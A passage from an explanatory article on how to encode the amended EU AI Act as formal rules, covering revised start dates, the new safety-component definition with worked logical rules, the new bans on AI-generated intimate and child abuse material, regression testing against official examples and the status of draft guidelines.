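| The definition of a safety component now explains "safety function" | Article 3(14) | 27 July 2026 |
| Components used solely for convenience and similar purposes are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety | Article 6(1a) and (1b) | 2 August 2028 for products |
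| A third-party check required solely for other risks, such as radio interference, no longer counts | Article 6(1c) | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate material without consent | Article 5(1)(ba) | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material | Article 5(1)(bb) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Article 113 | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
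| High-risk rules for Annex I products | Article 113 | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

Even one start date per provision may not be enough. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the three new paragraphs of Article 6 to 2 August 2028. That is right for products, but Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, for which Article 6 applies from 2 December 2027. Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so its exclusion should arguably start eight months earlier for a component in a water network than for one in a boiler. Read literally, neither date fits, because Article 113 ties both dates to systems "classified as high-risk", and Article 6(1a) keeps systems out of that group. The sensible reading is that the exclusion starts at the same time as the duties it removes.

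Moving a provision can change when it starts to apply, even if its wording stays much the same. The permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias in high-risk systems was in Article 10(5), among rules that do not yet apply. Legislators deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, in a chapter that already applies, so that providers could look for bias before the high-risk rules take effect. An encoder who kept the old link would cite a deleted paragraph and record the wrong start date.

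The regulation also moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act does not apply to it directly. It deletes point 1 of Section A without renumbering the other points, so links to the entries for toys and lifts still work.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, the date of the first unit's sale counts for all units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged design without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An encoding therefore needs the dates of the first sale and the last significant design change, and it should keep "is high-risk" separate from "has high-risk duties".

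The amendment is also relevant to Ireland's question about products whose makers may skip the third-party check by applying harmonised standards. Article 43(3) now provides that classification as high-risk does not affect that choice. This implies that such products can contain high-risk AI, which supports the reading in the Commission's compliance checker. The record for that reading should cite Article 43(3) as new support, though legislators did not change the disputed words in Article 6(1).

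The Commission must still specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. It must also add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Rules that mirror the text

An encoding is isomorphic when its structure mirrors that of the law. OASIS describes the ideal as a one-to-one correspondence between collections of rules and units of text, such as sections. With that correspondence, an encoder has one collection to revise when legislators amend one section.

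Without this correspondence, an encoder could misstate the two new bans. The European Commission's overview combines them into one item and counts nine prohibited practices, but Article 5(1) now has ten points. An encoder who worked from the overview might write a single rule for both kinds of material, with an exception for consent. Consent would then excuse a system that generates child sexual abuse material. In the Act, only point (ba) depends on consent. Point (bb), which covers child sexual abuse material, has a different exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as for police work in criminal proceedings.

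A new Article 5(1a) limits both bans, so its rules must link to both points. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce the banned material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce the banned material.

The bans apply to selling and using a system, so the encoded rules must too. A class called *ProhibitedSystem* could not express this. A company may lawfully sell an image editor with good safeguards, while a customer who bypasses them to make a fake nude of a colleague breaks the law. If the editor lacks safeguards, its provider breaks the law by selling it, but someone who uses it to retouch holiday photos does not.

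Of the three products used earlier to compare the Spanish and French drafts, the app built to make fake nudes is now illegal to sell. Whether the general image editor is banned depends on its safeguards. The generator of fake hospital videos is banned only if the videos show intimate parts or sexual activity.

### The heating scheduler before and after

The old Article 3(14) offered two ways to be a safety component:

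s₁: FulfilsSafetyFunction(x) ⇒ SafetyComponent(x)

s₂: FailureEndangersPersonsOrProperty(x) ⇒ SafetyComponent(x)

A fault in the heating scheduler does not endanger people or property, so s₂ does not apply. It was unclear whether s₁ applied, because the Act did not define a safety function. A cautious manufacturer might have concluded that it did, since the scheduler controls when a gas burner fires. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the old definition lacked the necessary clarity and risked making too many systems high-risk.

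Under the new definition, s₁ does not apply, because the scheduler is not meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Article 6(1a) and (1b) add two rules:

s₃: SolelyNonSafetyUse(x) ⇒ ¬SafetyComponent(x)

s₄: FailureEndangersHealthAndSafety(x) ⇒ SafetyComponent(x)

with s₃ > s₂ and s₄ > s₃

The encoder can represent the two paragraphs that legislators inserted by adding two rules and two priorities, without changing s₁ or s₂. In OWL, the encoder would have to rewrite the definition.

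| Component | Old definition | Amended Act, once all of it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Heating scheduler | Undecided, because "safety function" has no definition | Not a safety component |
| The same scheduler, also meant to keep pipes from freezing and bursting | Safety component (s₂) | Safety component (s₁ and s₂) |
| Combustion optimiser; a fault could release carbon monoxide | Safety component (s₂) | Safety component (s₄) |
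| Optimiser; a fault could only flood an empty cellar | Safety component (s₂) | Not a safety component (s₃), if "health and safety" excludes property |

With frost protection, the scheduler no longer serves *solely* non-safety purposes, so s₃ does not apply. The maker's next software update could therefore change the scheduler's classification even if the law stayed the same.

### Testing against official examples

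After every change, an encoder can rerun the tests based on official examples to check whether it introduced errors, a practice called regression testing in software development. The European Commission's draft guidelines give many such examples for safety components. Software that detects when safety-related parts wear out performs a safety function, as does software that brings a machine to a safe stop. Billing controls and service-quality monitoring do not. Purely financial loss and reputational harm do not count as endangerment, but psychological trauma can count as harm to health.

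The recitals of the amending regulation provide test cases for the new ban on intimate material. Brightening an existing intimate picture is not manipulation, and cartoonish depictions are outside the ban. Tests should also include dates. The encoding should classify an app designed to make fake nudes as permitted under Article 5 on 1 December 2026 and prohibited the next day.

After each change, the software runs every test and lists the results that differ. A lawyer then has to review each one, since the cause could be a mistake in the encoding, a real change in the law or an out-of-date expected answer. In the table above, the flooded cellar needs the closest review because its classification changes from yes to no, and nothing in the recitals suggests that legislators wanted to stop protecting property. The encoder should flag the result as disputed rather than accept the new answer.

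The software should list changed explanations as well as changed yes-or-no results. The combustion optimiser is a safety component both before and after the amendment, but the full explanation now includes s₄. An encoder who forgot s₄ would still get the right answer until s₃ was added.

An amendment can also cause errors far from the article it changes. One axiom suggested earlier makes anything with an intended purpose an AI system, because Article 3(12) defines the term only for AI systems. The new Article 3(14) refers to the intended purpose of a *component*, which may be purely mechanical. If the encoder uses the same property for AI systems and components, the reasoner will infer that a pressure-relief valve is an AI system once someone records the valve's purpose. A test that the valve is not an AI system would catch this, and a separate property for components would fix it.

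Passing such tests is weaker evidence if the encoder wrote the rules while looking at the same examples. Holding back some examples until the rules are finished makes the test fairer.

### Guidance that is still a draft

The record should show which results depend on guidance and which follow from the Act alone. LegalRuleML has one list for legal sources and another for material that is not legal text but matters for the encoding, and the guidelines fit best in the second. The name of the issuing authority does not reliably show whether a text is binding, because the Commission issues both non-binding guidelines and binding delegated acts. With sources separated this way, software can run each case twice, once with all the rules and once with only those from binding text. If the result changes, it depends on the guidelines.

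Before the amendment, the heating scheduler was such a case because only the draft guidelines explained what a safety function was. Article 3(14) now contains nearly the same explanation, so the encoder can link to the law instead of the draft.

Small differences in wording are another reason to keep the sources separate. Article 3(14) covers a component whose failure "endangers" people or property, and Article 6(1b) covers one whose failure "would endanger" health and safety. The draft guidelines use "could endanger", but add that a purely theoretical possibility is not enough. The law firm Slaughter and May says the draft excludes comfort and convenience components whose failure is "unlikely to endanger" health and safety. Only the wording in the two articles is law, and the four phrases could lead to different answers for a fault that happens once in a million hours.

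The final guidelines had not appeared by early December 2026, although the Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was due by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable and that even the final version will not be binding.

The draft quotes the old text of Article 3(14), so the European Commission will have to revise at least that passage. Paragraph numbers may shift, and the Commission has said that it may update the examples. Links to the guidelines should therefore include the version date, and the encoder should keep a copy of the May draft. When the final version appears, the encoder can compare the examples one by one, update the expected answers and run the tests again. If the Commission later withdraws an example that a provider relied on in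 2026, the provider will still need to show what the draft contained at the time.
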